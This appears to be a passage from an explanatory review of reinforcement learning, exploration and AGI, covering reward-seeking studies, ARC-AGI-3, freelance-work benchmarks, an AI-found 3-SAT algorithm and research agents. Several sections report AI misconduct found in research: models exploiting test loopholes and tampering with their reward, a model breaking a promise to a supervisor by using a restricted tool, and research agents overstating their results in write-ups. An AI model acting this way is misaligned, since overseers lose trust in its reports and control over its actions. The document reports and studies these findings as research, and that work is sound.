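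Greater reliability lets a model get more from the text it has already learned from, but it doesn't supply facts missing from that text. Those facts have to come from the environment, for example from a program that fails or an experiment with a surprising result.

### When models learn what the grader wants

Training data that a model generates for itself is only as good as the check applied to it. If a program can pass a software test by detecting the test instead of doing the job, training will reinforce that trick, which researchers call reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with deliberate loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

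Reward-seeking is a broader tendency, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that belief. It is hard to detect because a model trying to help and a model trying to score well behave the same way when the grader rewards helpful behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's texts said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's texts said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.

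In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Before reading any invented texts, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often as it did after reading the texts about finishing, so the large effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

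These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was a course project on a single family of models, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result is evidence that verifiable rewards don't automatically produce reward-seeking.

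The tendency could spread through the scoring rule. Suppose that both correct solutions in the earlier group of eight, and one of the wrong ones, include a guess about what the grader will check. Those three solutions' scores add up to about +2.9, so the update makes such guesses more common, even if they contributed nothing to the correct answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In simulated training, the equation closely matched how such traits spread. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which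 training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

One of those pressures may come from the varied training that Bi's idea of AGI seems to require. A habit that helps only with coding is no use on a negotiation task, but working out what the grader rewards can help on both. In the model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it is very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis from a toy model, but it means developers can't assume that adding more kinds of tasks will fix the problem.

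## Have later results supported his view of exploration and AGI?

Bi said that AGI "is not just about solving math problems", because a general system must also handle new domains, tasks and environments. He expected exploration to be key to scientific discovery. The only reasoning Columbia Engineering reports for this is his remark that human science rests on "inspiration and iteration".

Researchers can test much of this by putting a system in a game it has never seen, giving it paid work from many fields, or setting it an open problem. It is harder to test whether exploration is "key", because a model can explore well but succeed for another reason. Bi's closing remark, that recent surprises should make people question what they think is impossible, is advice, so no result can prove it wrong. But it assumes that every few months something "once thought impossible" becomes real. That is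 easiest to check when someone wrote down beforehand what was thought impossible.

Exploration can happen during training or during use. In training, a system tries uncertain actions and its weights change according to the results. The "curiosity-driven exploration" Bi mentioned is usually of this kind. Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley published a well-known version in 2017. Their system learns to predict the results of its actions and earns extra reward when a prediction is wrong, which pushes it toward parts of a game it can't yet predict. A screen of random static can trap such a system, because static never becomes predictable. A finished model can also explore while its weights stay fixed, by trying things and keeping notes. Most of the results since the lecture show this second kind of exploration.

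### Adapting to unfamiliar games

On 25 March 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, announced ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on both finishing and the number of actions used, so a system that tries everything until something works scores badly. As a baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

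When the benchmark launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent on an adapted setup in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for the same model on the standard setup.

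On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers such features fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted score therefore doesn't come from game-specific software. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted scores hardly depend on how long the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra got 96.7 percent even at the setting with no reasoning, against 35.2 percent on the standard setup. This suggests that on the standard setup it failed mostly by losing track of what it had learned, not by failing to learn it.

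GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That surprised the foundation, which had expected even winning machines to need much more trial and error than people.

The results support Bi's distinction between solving problems and interacting with environments. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which worked examples show the rule, but only 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to find the rule by exploring. OpenAI reported a much higher score for the model with different settings, so part of the gap came from the test setup. By September the gap had closed, at least for the best models with good memory.

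A perfect score is not proof of AGI, as ARC Prize warned when it launched the test. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a developer could prepare a model for them by training it on many similar games.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to what Bi meant by generalizing across domains. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. An agent receives the same brief and files that the human professional had. Human judges then compare the two results, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

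In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The same table gives about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra.

That is very fast progress, though the scoring exaggerates how sudden it was. A project that is nine-tenths right fails, so a model can improve for a long time without passing and then start passing many projects at once. GPT-6 Astra learns nearly every unfamiliar game more efficiently than most people but still fails about four in five freelance projects, so skill at adapting to small, tidy worlds doesn't automatically carry over to messy ones. The index is also weak evidence about exploration, because the client has already decided what the goal is.

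### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The strongest evidence for Bi's view of discovery comes from mathematics. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to determine whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition names three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". With n switches there are 2^n settings, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Computer scientists had found better methods than trying them all, but even the best took roughly 1.31^n steps, so each extra switch multiplied the work by about 1.31.

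In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). More than 800 papers have relied on this hypothesis or a stronger one.

An internal Claude model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. In the statement accompanying its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model found a similar algorithm on the same day.

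The model had to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The running time of its method is 2^O(n log log n / √log n). Ignoring the constant hidden in the O and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent is 0.75n when n is 2^64 and 0.5n when n is 2^256. The multiplier keeps falling toward zero, so no fixed c can work, but it falls too slowly for the algorithm to be of practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version amounts to trying every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

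Anthropic checked the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean guarantees that the steps establish the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem matches the one in the paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models made that comparison. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read the formal statement by hand but did not compare it with the paper. The Lean proof also measured time on a theoretical machine, whereas the paper describes something closer to an ordinary computer. In early November, another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks that connect the two.

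People have also proved the result in other ways. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who credit themselves with the main ideas and ChatGPT with extensive help in exploring approaches.

This is very strong evidence for Bi's closing remark, because the hypothesis was a precise, published statement that something could not be done. Work on the Riemann hypothesis provides similar evidence about timing. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt by Claude that failed to prove it but improved a related bound. By late November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

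The remark doesn't help much in predicting which barriers will fall next. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, and that results that depended on the old hypothesis may still be true.

### Where research agents stopped exploring

AI systems have done much worse at research in their own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they haven't seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model reviews its mistakes using feedback and learns from its own corrections. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments costing thousands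 of dollars. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully matching the method, but they already knew about it.

This was one method, chosen because it had worked, and the comparison leaves out the human researchers who tried other ideas and failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which makes that model's result particularly hard to interpret.

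In their own study, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The original researchers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

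The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they gave up on those ideas too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours based on small experiments. It didn't change direction in the remaining 110 hours, and argued instead that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that the work wasn't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

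Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two papers, that the graders knew an AI had written the work, and that the core team was already skeptical of runaway self-improvement. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the negative result. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them.

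These failures are good evidence for Bi's claim that exploration matters, since the agents had the technical skill but lacked the persistence to look further. They also suggest why models have done so much better in mathematics, where a flawed proof fails a check and the model can try again. When a promising idea is tested on too little data, it looks like a bad idea, and no automatic check reveals the mistake.

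The gap may be closing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for the evaluation group METR and reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In the same month, though, *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on a benchmark of 25 autonomous machine learning research problems.

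### Did reinforcement learning cause the progress?

None of these results shows what caused the improvement. A model that explores a game well may have learned this through reinforcement learning, but better pretraining, longer reasoning or better memory could also explain it. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups differed by 37 percentage points because of memory alone, with no change to its weights. In the 3-SAT case, 14 million tokens of work on one problem allowed a lot of searching, but Anthropic didn't explain in its statement how the model had learned to search.

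The companies disclose too little for outsiders to separate these causes. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's training data as a mixture of public internet material, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The description gives no amounts and doesn't distinguish pretraining data from reinforcement learning data. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page document on the models' safety doesn't mention this.

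The best causal evidence still comes from smaller, controlled experiments like those of Khatri and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning raised performance on problems held out from training. Those were mostly mathematics problems, which Bi said were not enough. A direct test of his view would be to run ARC-AGI-3 on checkpoints of one model from before, during and after reinforcement learning, with the same memory and number of tokens. OpenAI has such checkpoints, since Højmark and colleagues used several from o3. Outsiders could try it with Olmo 3, whose checkpoints are public, but a model that small would probably score close to zero at every stage.
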